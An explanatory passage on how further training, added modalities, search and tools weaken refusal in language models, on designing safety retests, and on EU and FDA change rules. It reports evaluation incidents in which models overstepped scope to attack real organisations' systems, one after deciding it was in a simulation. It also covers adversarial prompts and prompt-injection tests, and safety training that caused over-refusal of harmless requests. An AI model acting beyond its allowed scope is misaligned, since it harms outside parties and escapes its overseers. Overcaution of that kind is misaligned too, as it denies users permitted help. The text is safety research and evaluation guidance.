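A training step on L_new also lowers L_old if their gradients point in similar directions, but raises it if the gradients oppose each other, which researchers call *interference*. Just after refusal training, ∇L_old is close to zero, so the first steps do little harm. But L_new includes no penalty for breaking the old rule, so the damage can build up as the weights move, which researchers call *forgetting*.

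### Harmless data that weakens refusal

Further training can change a model's behaviour even when the new examples are harmless. In *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three open language models on four harmless text datasets using LoRA, which keeps the original weights and trains a small correction to add to them. The correction applies to every input, so it can change how a model responds to requests unlike the training examples.

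They then asked each model 5,000 plain harmful questions and 5,000 adversarial ones, worded to get past refusals. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers. "Rewritten" means another model had put the training answers into a clear layout with headings and lists, without changing their meaning.

| Training data | Llama-3, plain | Llama-3, adversarial | Mistral, plain | Qwen2, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
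| None | 4.4 | 36.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Singapore culture | 4.1 | 29.0 | 21.7 | 4.4 |
| Medicine | 15.3 | 95.8 | 41.2 | 11.1 |
| Medicine, rewritten | 4.5 | 70.3 | 37.7 | 6.3 |
| Python code | 4.3 | 73.4 | 29.8 | 3.2 |
| Python code, rewritten | 2.7 | 36.7 | 21.3 | 5.7 |
| Science and mathematics | 3.7 | 57.3 | 46.7 | 5.6 |
| Science and mathematics, rewritten | 1.5 | 32.2 | 12.2 | 5.3 |

Training on the medical data weakened refusal in all three models, while training on the Singapore data did little harm. Training on code left Llama-3's responses to plain harmful questions unchanged but doubled its rate of unsafe responses to adversarial ones, so a test with only plain questions would have missed the damage.

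Li, Chen and colleagues conclude that aligned models prefer a structured layout. However, Llama-3.1-8B rewrote the answers, and that model has had its own safety training and is closely related to Llama-3. Answers in its style may have been closer to what Llama-3 would have written anyway, and training on such answers changes the weights less.

Wording matters as well as layout. Thousands of the answers about Singapore contain phrases such as "as an AI". When the researchers rewrote this dataset in the style of the medical one, Llama-3's unsafe rate on plain questions was 3.1% with these phrases and 39.3% without them. Removing the phrases raised Mistral's rate from 24.0% to 38.0%, but Qwen2's only from 4.3% to 5.8%. Llama-3 may associate the phrases with the assistant role in which it learned to refuse.

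These datasets contain only text. The studies that Zou and colleagues cite found little loss of safety in the language model itself after visual instruction tuning, the stage that teaches it to answer questions about pictures. But harmless visual training can weaken refusal. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) studied *visual grounding*, in which a model responds with a point or a box on the picture instead of words. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 1,548 ordinary grounding examples, along with harmless questions and 20 refusals in words. The model's refusal rate for grounding requests that called for a stereotype fell from 15.0% to zero.

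Training for agent tasks can also damage a model's safety behaviour. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train search agents on about 79,000 factual questions. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct, with a small penalty for bad formatting, and did not take safety into account. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers from Qwen-2.5-7B on three sets of harmful requests. RRB and StrongREJECT contain mostly plain requests, and WildTeaming contains disguised ones.

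| System | RRB | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no search | 16.2 | 14.3 | 81.7 |
| Search agent before training | 29.1 | 27.3 | 83.9 |
| Search agent trained with PPO | 32.4 | 36.3 | 87.3 |
| Search agent trained with GRPO | 23.0 | 20.0 | 78.8 |

Search alone made the model less safe, and training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, made it another 3 to 9 points less safe. PPO made the smaller Qwen-2.5-3B about 11 points less safe on both RRB and StrongREJECT. But training the 7B agent with another algorithm, GRPO, made it safer than it was before training, and it answered factual questions about as well as the PPO agent.

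Zhan and colleagues report that they penalised departures from the original model's behaviour more strongly when training with GRPO. This might explain why GRPO did less damage, but not why it improved safety. The GRPO agent's safe answers were also less helpful, so it may have refused more often. Training for a useful task evidently doesn't always weaken refusal, even when the reward ignores safety.

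### Harmful pictures, tested with and without pictures

Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, report much greater damage, but their training data was harmful. They trained Gemma3-4B on 1,500 photographs of faces, each with a leading question and a racist answer. They tested it on unrelated prompts and had another model score the responses from 0 to 100 for *misalignment*, a broad measure covering harmful content, bias and missing caution.

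The *rank* of a LoRA correction limits how complex the change to the weights can be. At rank 128, the average score was 41 on text-only prompts and 71 on prompts with pictures. At rank 8, it was 1 on text-only prompts, close to the original model's score, and 39 on prompts with pictures.

The text-only result is direct evidence that training with pictures can change behaviour when there is no picture. The gap between the two scores is much harder to interpret, because the questions changed along with the modality. The text prompts covered general knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, while the picture prompts were questions about everyday photographs. The scoring model was also instructed to count misdescribing a picture as a sign of misalignment, which can raise only the picture scores. One response that described a skydiving scene absent from the picture scored 95.

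Gulati and Raval also found that a mixture with only 10% harmful examples did substantial damage. They report a score of 39.12 ± 1.51 for it, the same as for rank 8 with entirely harmful data, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.

Retraining the damaged model on about 2,000 safe examples from an unrelated subject partly repaired it. The picture score fell from 71 to 41, still far above the original model's 1.4. The study didn't measure whether the retrained model refused more harmless requests.

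### Safety training for each modality

A more common repair is to train a model on harmful requests paired with safe responses. In *Omni-SafetyBench*, Pan, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how far such training transfers from one modality to another. Their benchmark turns each of 972 harmful requests into 24 versions, such as a spoken request or an image with text and sound.

They trained separate copies of MiniCPM-o-2.6, which accepts text, images and audio, on four existing safety datasets. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers among the inputs that the model understood:

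| Safety training | Text | Image and text | Audio and text | Image, audio and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6 | 62.3 | 49.8 | 61.3 |
| HH-Harmless (text) | 5.7 | 40.5 | 26.8 | 40.1 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (text) | 7.8 | 50.4 | 36.5 | 51.8 |
| VLGuard (images and text) | 5.6 | 13.6 | 16.9 | 25.2 |
| SPA-VL (images and text) | 5.7 | 15.6 | 16.9 | 20.1 |

To compare improvements from different starting points, Pan and colleagues combine harmful answers and refusals into a safety score with a maximum of 1. They then calculate what share of the possible improvement the training achieved:

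share recovered = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before).

Every dataset recovered most on the combination of modalities it contained. HH-Harmless recovered 48% on text, but 25% on images with text and 26% on text, images and audio together. VLGuard recovered 69% on images with text, 57% on audio with text and 51% on all three.

The image datasets improved safety on text as much as the better text dataset did, and on audio, which they didn't contain, more than either text dataset did. SPA-VL, one of the image datasets, used the same training method as the text datasets, so the method doesn't explain its advantage, although differences in the examples might. These results suggest that a model can become safer on every channel without separate safety examples for each. Even so, at least a fifth of the answers to combined image, audio and text inputs remained harmful.

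Pan and colleagues then converted HH-Harmless and VLGuard into four forms: text, image with text, audio with text, and all three together. They trained a separate copy of the model on each converted dataset and tested it on the same form. The copies did only slightly better than models trained on the original data, and the share recovered was still lowest for all three modalities together. The researchers conclude that harm is inherently harder to recognise in such inputs, so the same number of examples has less effect. This is plausible, but they didn't test a larger dataset or one that mixed all the forms.

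The training hardly affected the model's ordinary abilities. Its accuracy on OmniBench fell from 44.8% to between 42.6% and 44.0%. But the researchers didn't report how often it refused harmless requests that look sensitive, which matters because a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score.

Training on VLGuard may make a model refuse far too many harmless requests. Shayegani and colleagues cite an experiment in which it raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's refusals on MOSSBench, a test of harmless requests with pictures, from 21.0% to 95.0%. That figure may not apply to MiniCPM, but some of VLGuard's advantage in the table could come from refusing requests indiscriminately.

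### Refusing to point

Visual grounding, like a tool call, adds a new kind of output, since a robot or program can act directly on the coordinates the model gives. Shayegani and colleagues built 15,401 pairs of harmful requests about pictures, with one request in each pair asking for an answer in words and the other for a point or box. Averaged across five models, the refusal rate for direct harm was 63% in words but 19% for grounding. The rates were 76% and 17% for social stereotypes, and 44% and 13% for robot safety.

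VisionReasoner-7B writes out its reasoning before it responds. This reasoning favoured refusal on 64.5% of the stereotype requests, but the model still marked someone in the picture in over 99% of cases.

To repair this, the researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 120 refusals, 100 of them for grounding requests. They added the 1,548 ordinary grounding examples and 1,400 harmless requests, many on sensitive subjects. The target answers to the harmless requests were correct answers from the original model, which helps preserve its existing behaviour.

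None of the training examples concerned robot safety, but refusal of harmful grounding requests in that domain rose from 4.9% to 68.9%. With 164 test requests, the margin of error is about 7 points. Refusal was 97% for requests involving harm to a person, but only 64% for harm to property and 59% for harm to the robot. The domain was also not entirely new, because Gemini 3.5 Flash had rewritten both the robot-safety requests and much of the training data.

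The next table gives refusal rates, in percent, for Qwen3-VL-8B trained on different mixtures of data. Each pair shows the rate for grounding, then the rate for answers in words. The last column gives the rate of wrong refusals on MOSSBench.

| Safety examples in training | Direct harm | Stereotypes | Robot safety | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.7 / 78.0 | 15.0 / 88.8 | 4.9 / 45.7 | 15.3 |
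| Both forms | 96.5 / 92.9 | 92.8 / 93.0 | 68.9 / 79.9 | 24.7 |
| Words only | 1.8 / 86.5 | 0.0 / 88.3 | 3.0 / 63.4 | 27.3 |
| Grounding only | 94.2 / 95.6 | 91.7 / 96.3 | 71.3 / 84.8 | 55.0 |
| Grounding refusals, harmless requests in both forms | 98.6 / 86.8 | 92.4 / 91.7 | 89.6 / 88.4 | 27.0 |

Training on refusals in words didn't raise refusal of grounding requests at all, whereas training on grounding refusals also raised refusal in words. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the words-only mixture had 20 refusals and the grounding-only mixture had 100. Shayegani and colleagues reply that 20 were enough to raise refusal in words. That doesn't show that 20 would be enough for grounding, since the original model already refused most of those requests in words but very few grounding requests. The 1,548 ordinary grounding examples also trained the model to give coordinates whenever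 asked, and the words-only mixture had no grounding refusals to counteract this.

Some of what carried over from grounding to words was a general tendency to refuse. With grounding examples alone, wrong refusals on MOSSBench rose by almost 40 points, more than correct refusals in words rose in any of the three domains. The mixture in the last row is better evidence of transfer. It contained no refusals in words, but it did include harmless questions to answer in words. Refusal of harmful requests in words still rose in every domain, and wrong refusals rose by only about 12 points. (This mixture had 300 refusals, and its grounding refusals kept the usual output format with placeholder coordinates, so the comparison with the other rows isn't exact.)

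When the researchers left out the harmless examples, the model refused at least 99.8% of harmful grounding requests, but it also refused every harmless grounding request in the stereotype test.

Training on both forms raised wrong refusals on MOSSBench from 15.3% to 24.7%. VisionReasoner-7B's wrong refusals rose from 2.3% to 13.0%, while its refusals of harmful grounding requests about robot safety rose from 3.0% to 85.4%. A system prompt gave Qwen3-VL-8B a worse trade-off. Instructing the model to refuse harmful requests, and allowing placeholder coordinates as a refusal, raised grounding refusals for direct harm to only 39.5% and raised wrong verbal refusals on a matching set of harmless requests from zero to 43.7%.

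### Rewarding safe searches

A search agent can send a harmful query before it writes its answer. Zhan and colleagues first tried filters on their PPO-trained agent. Blocking unsafe queries lowered its rate of harmful answers only from 32.4% to 30.5% on RRB and from 36.3% to 31.1% on StrongREJECT. Removing unsafe documents had even less effect.

They then retrained the original model on a mixture of the factual questions and about 12,000 disguised requests from WildTeaming. Their method, SafeSearch, keeps the reward for correct answers to factual questions. For the WildTeaming requests, apart from a formatting penalty and an overall scale, the reward is

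R = r_final + 0.01 × Σₜ 0.9^(t−1) v(qₜ).

The final reward r_final is −1.5 for an unsafe answer. Otherwise, it is a helpfulness score from 1 (a flat refusal) to 4 (a full answer). v(qₜ) is +1 if the t-th search query is safe and −3.5 if it is unsafe. An unsafe query followed by a safe one contributes 0.01 × (−3.5 + 0.9), or −0.026.

The next table compares SafeSearch with versions that lack one or both of the extra rewards, all using Qwen-2.5-7B and PPO. Helpfulness is the average score of safe answers on RRB. The last column gives wrong refusals on OR-Bench, a test of harmless requests that sound harmful. All figures except helpfulness are percentages.

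| Training reward | Harmful, RRB | Harmful, StrongREJECT | Helpfulness | Used search, RRB | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 32.4 | 36.3 | 2.55 | 72.8 | 1.0 |
| SafeSearch | 2.2 | 0.2 | 2.69 | 21.8 | 12.1 |
| SafeSearch without query reward | 8.9 | 5.8 | 2.42 | 41.9 | not tested |
| SafeSearch without helpfulness reward | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.81 | 31.9 | 27.3 |
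| SafeSearch without either | 3.0 | 0.2 | 1.84 | 15.3 | not tested |

The query reward has a surprisingly large effect given that it never exceeds a tenth of a point, possibly because the agent receives it at the end of the query itself, which makes the step at fault easier to identify during training. But a reward for safe final answers was enough to make the agent safe. The query reward helped mainly when the researchers also rewarded helpfulness, which gives the agent a reason to search and answer instead of refusing.

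SafeSearch preserved the agent's accuracy on factual questions, which was 54.9% on TriviaQA with or without the safety training. The training worked less well in the 3B model, which still gave harmful answers to 14% of RRB requests and 49% of WildTeaming requests.

GPT-OSS-20B judged answers for both the training reward and the main results, so the agent may partly have learned to satisfy that judge. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged the 7B agents instead, SafeSearch's harmful rates were 7.2% on RRB, 5.9% on StrongREJECT and 15.7% on WildTeaming. These rates are still about 80% to 85% lower than those of the agent trained only for correct answers, but the reduction in the main results was more than 90%.

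SafeSearch wrongly refuses 12.1% of OR-Bench prompts, compared with 5.4% for the untrained search agent and 1.0% for the agent trained only for correct answers. The helpfulness reward limited wrong refusals, which reached 27.3% without it. Zhan and colleagues add that some of the 12.1% are debatable. In one case, a response counted as a refusal under OR-Bench's criteria even though the agent had declined only part of the request and offered a safe alternative.

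## Testing again after a channel is added

The SafeSearch agent's measured rate of harmful answers depended on which model judged them. A tester's choice of judge can make a rule look more reliable than it is, and so can decisions about what to compare, which outputs to score and how many runs to make.

### Designing the comparison

In a *matched comparison*, the tester puts the same request to the same system with and without the new channel. Suppose a system refuses 285 of 300 harmful requests without the channel and 270 with it, a drop of 5 percentage points. Let n be the number of requests, b the number that the system refuses only without the channel, and c the number that it refuses only with it. The drop is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

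√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

If b = 18 and c = 3, the standard error is 1.5 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about 2 to 8 points. With two different sets of 300 requests and the same refusal rates, the interval would run from about 1 to 9 points. The tester would need about twice as many requests in each set to get the same precision as the matched comparison.

The two counts can also show changes that don't affect the refusal rate. If b and c were both 20, the refusal rate would stay the same, but 40 requests would get a different response. Some of these differences may be random, so the tester should also run the requests twice without the channel and count how many responses change.

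Each of the four test cases needs its own control:

| New channel | Compare the response with | Control | Mistake the control prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | The response with the channel closed | Harmless requests that sound sensitive | Overlooking a rise in wrong refusals |
| Irrelevant content | The response with the channel closed | A question about the content | Testing a channel that the system can't read |
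| Relevant content | A target response chosen in advance | The same content with an ordinary request | Rewarding refusal whenever such content appears |
| Content moved from the old channel | The response to the typed original | Harmless content moved in the same way | Counting a failure to understand as a refusal |

The four retrieval conditions in *RAG-Safety-Bench* come close to the first three rows.

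If the system can act, its score has to count its actions, including any it takes before refusing in words. Conditioned divergence does this by measuring the share of requests refused in chat that still lead to an unsafe tool call. Evaluators have to report it with the rate of tool use for harmless requests.

A model can also appear safe because it fails to understand the input. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful pictures, understands 40 of them and complies with 10 requests. Its unsafe rate is 10% overall but 25% among the pictures it understood. If better vision lets it understand 80 pictures and it complies with 20 requests, the overall rate doubles, but the rate among understood pictures is still 25%, so the rule is no less reliable. The tester could check understanding by asking the model to describe harmless pictures of similar difficulty, since it may decline to describe harmful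 pictures that it understands.

### How many tests are enough

If a system fails with probability p on each test and the tests are independent, it passes all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Zero failures in 300 tests put an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. To allow for one failure and still claim the same bound, the tester has to plan about 470 tests.

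With six channels, each open or closed, there are 2⁶ − 1 = 63 combinations with at least one channel open. Running 300 tests of each takes 18,900 runs. The 95% confidence applies to each combination's bound separately, so if all 63 had a true failure rate of 1%, about three would still pass every test by luck. For 95% confidence in all the bounds together, the tester needs about 711 tests of each combination, or nearly 45,000 runs.

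These totals are based on each channel being either open or closed. If a channel can be closed or in any of the four test cases, there are 5⁶ − 1 = 15,624 combinations, and testing each one 300 times would take about 4.7 million runs.

The tests also have to be independent. Thirty requests in ten wordings each make 300 runs, but if the system treats all the wordings of a request alike, they count as only 30 tests, and the bound is about 10%.

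Rare combinations need their own tests even when requests are drawn in the proportions expected in use. If 18,900 such runs produced no failure, the overall failure rate would be at most about 0.016%. But a combination that accounts for 0.5% of use would appear in only about 95 of those runs, so its own failure rate could still be about 3%.

To test fewer combinations, a tester has to assume something about how the channels interact:

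| Assumption | Combinations to test | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 18,900 |
| A combination fails no more often than its worst pair of channels | 21 | 6,300 |
| A combination fails no more often than its worst single channel | 6 | 1,800 |
| Opening another channel never lowers the failure rate | 1 (all open) | 300 |

The last assumption requires the least testing, but there is good evidence against it. Random articles lowered the rate of harmful answers in all five models that Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested. A system might therefore pass with every channel open because one channel hides a failure that another causes.

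The assumption about single channels fits some of Pan and colleagues' results. Before safety training, MiniCPM-o-2.6 gave harmful answers about as often to requests that combined an image, audio and text as to those with only an image and text. After safety training on VLGuard, it gave harmful answers clearly more often to the full combination than to an image with text or audio with text. A tester who confirms the assumption for one version of a model therefore can't rely on it after further training.

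A weaker assumption is that any request that fails with a combination of channels also fails with at least one pair of them. This guarantees much less than the assumption about the worst pair, because different pairs may fail on different requests. Six channels form 15 pairs, so if each pair fails on 1% of requests, the full combination could fail on up to 15%.

Developers can also make some tests unnecessary by preventing certain combinations from occurring. Permanently closing one of six channels leaves 31 combinations, which take 9,300 runs to test instead of 18,900. This is safer than assuming the channels don't interact, as long as the program that closes the channel works.

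### How developers compare settings

In July 2025 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT agent, a model related to its earlier o3 that could use browsers, a terminal and outside sources such as Google Drive. To limit the risk from injected instructions, OpenAI disabled the product's memory and restricted the terminal's network access. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives results for several channels, some of them alongside results for Operator, the company's earlier browser agent. These are the percentages of correct behaviour:

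| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator (4o) | Operator (o3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring injected instructions, text browser | 99.5 | not given | not given |
| Ignoring injected instructions, visual browser | 95 | 82 | 89 |
| Protecting data already in the conversation | 78 | 75 | 80 |
| Protecting data the agent would have to fetch | 67 | 58 | 75 |
| Refusing high-stakes financial tasks | 89 | 92 | 98 |
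| Asking the user before a relevant action | 91.0 | 90.8 | 92.1 |

OpenAI used artificial examples to test the text browser but based the visual browser's tests on scenarios that people had found while trying to break the system, so the first two rows don't show that the visual browser is riskier. The injection tests also covered only the model, without the filters and monitors around it.

Better results in text didn't guarantee better results for actions. On OpenAI's harder set of conversations, ChatGPT agent scored above o3 in all eleven categories of forbidden content. But it refused fewer high-stakes financial tasks than the o3-based version of Operator. The models and their tools differ, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of adding a channel.

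Other parts of the card come closer to a controlled comparison. Because the agent can always browse, OpenAI compared its factual accuracy with that of o3 with browsing enabled. OpenAI also tested for gender stereotypes with and without tools, and found that the agent did slightly better than earlier models in both settings.

Some of the samples were very small. The agent passed all eight manual tests for mistakenly sharing sensitive data and all ten for high-stakes decisions based on personal data. By the exact formula, the failure rates could still be as high as 31% and 26%. For its capability tests, OpenAI estimates uncertainty by resampling the model's attempts, and warns that the resulting intervals can be too narrow when a pass rate is near 0% or 100%. If every attempt passed, every resample also has a 100% pass rate, so the interval has zero width.

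SecureBio, an outside group, was testing the agent's knowledge of biology when the product apparently changed. The agent began to answer after one short step instead of searching and running code, and its scores on the questions tested fell below o3's. In a safety test, a similar change could make an agent look more cautious when it had only stopped using its tools, so a tester should record whether the tools worked.

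Later cards also treat channels separately. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has sections on forbidden content, vision, accidental destruction of data, and confirmations during computer use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) covers vision and prompt injection as well as text. Separate tests help find failures in each setting, but they measure the effect of a channel only if the requests match across channels.

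### Live internet access during tests

In two cases from 2026, models acted on real systems during tests of their ability to attack computers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left the connection open.

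The three models behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but concluded that it was in a simulation, and software it published ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that this wasn't a controlled comparison. Each model had a different challenge, so the newest model's better behaviour may have come from clearer evidence in its environment.

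The failure rate with live access can't be calculated, because Anthropic doesn't report how many of the 141,006 runs had a working connection. Six failures is about one in 23,500 of all runs, but if only 60 runs had a connection, the rate among them would be 10%. The models also ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses in its public products and says would have blocked the behaviour.

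The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had opened the connection on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models in July 2026, with internet access enabled and without the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. AISI found no real-world harm from these actions.

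Of the 10 runs with a recorded unsanctioned action, one involved GPT-5.6 Sol (1 of its 35 runs, or 3%) and nine involved Mythos 5 (9 of 43, or 21%). The 95% interval for Mythos would be roughly 10% to 36% if its runs were independent, but they weren't fully independent because some agents found and reused accounts and materials that an earlier agent had left online. The other five models had no recorded unsanctioned action in 44 runs, but with about nine runs each, any one of them could still have a failure rate of nearly 30%.

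Both cases prove the behaviour is possible, and a single failure is enough to refute the claim that a model never attacks real systems. Neither establishes how much internet access contributed. AISI designed its evaluation to compare two simulated networks, not runs with and without internet access. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear unsolvable to the agent within the permitted scope. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, since agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

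Repeating the tests on a simulated internet would be a better control than repeating them offline, where a model can't reach a real organisation, however willing it is to attack one. The simulation would include systems outside the permitted scope, and the tests would separately vary whether the model can reach them and whether the prompt states the scope. This would also test Anthropic's view that clearer instructions would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

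### When the rules require a new assessment

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers added tools. Its safety and security chapter applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Code is voluntary, according to the Future of Life Institute's online guide, but developers who sign it agree to report to the EU's AI Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification. The Code's examples include a material change in what a model can do through access to additional tools, and a material change in how other systems use the model.

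Before releasing a deliberate change of this kind, the developer must complete the update and a full risk assessment. The developer may reuse parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. The Code also calls for lighter tests at trigger points that each developer defines, for example by elapsed time, computing power or the model's access to tools. Its glossary lists ways to show that a result is sound, including adequate sample sizes, statistical power and varying one part of an evaluation at a time.

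Developers have much discretion in deciding what counts as "material". The chapter also covers only *systemic risks*, which include large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control over a model, so it might not cover a tool that makes a model more willing to open one patient's record without permission. The duties fall on the model's developer, so a hospital that merely connects the model to its records system has none under this chapter.

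In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers seek approval for planned changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that such a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and validating them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises the plan, the maker can make the changes it describes without a new submission for each.

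The current FDA guidance, from August 2025, replaced a December 2024 version. *2024 FDA Guidance* (Innolitics, 2024), a consultancy's transcript of the earlier version, explains that the law generally requires a new submission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, unless an authorised plan covers the change. A maker who adds a sensor to a diagnostic device would therefore need a new submission or an authorised plan if the new readings could significantly affect the diagnosis. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) report in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the current guidance also explains when a change still requires a new submission.

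The earlier version asked makers to set acceptance criteria in advance and to test on data independent of the training data, generally from different sites. These are good requirements for testing any added channel, because a developer who sets the acceptable failure rate after seeing the results can always choose one that the system meets. For example, a test plan for the eye-disease classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues studied could have set the required accuracy on a new type of camera, and the number of images to test, before anyone connected the camera.

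An FDA plan covers only changes the maker foresaw, while the EU Code can also apply to a tool nobody had thought of when the model was released. But under the Code, the developer decides whether the new tool matters enough to require another assessment.
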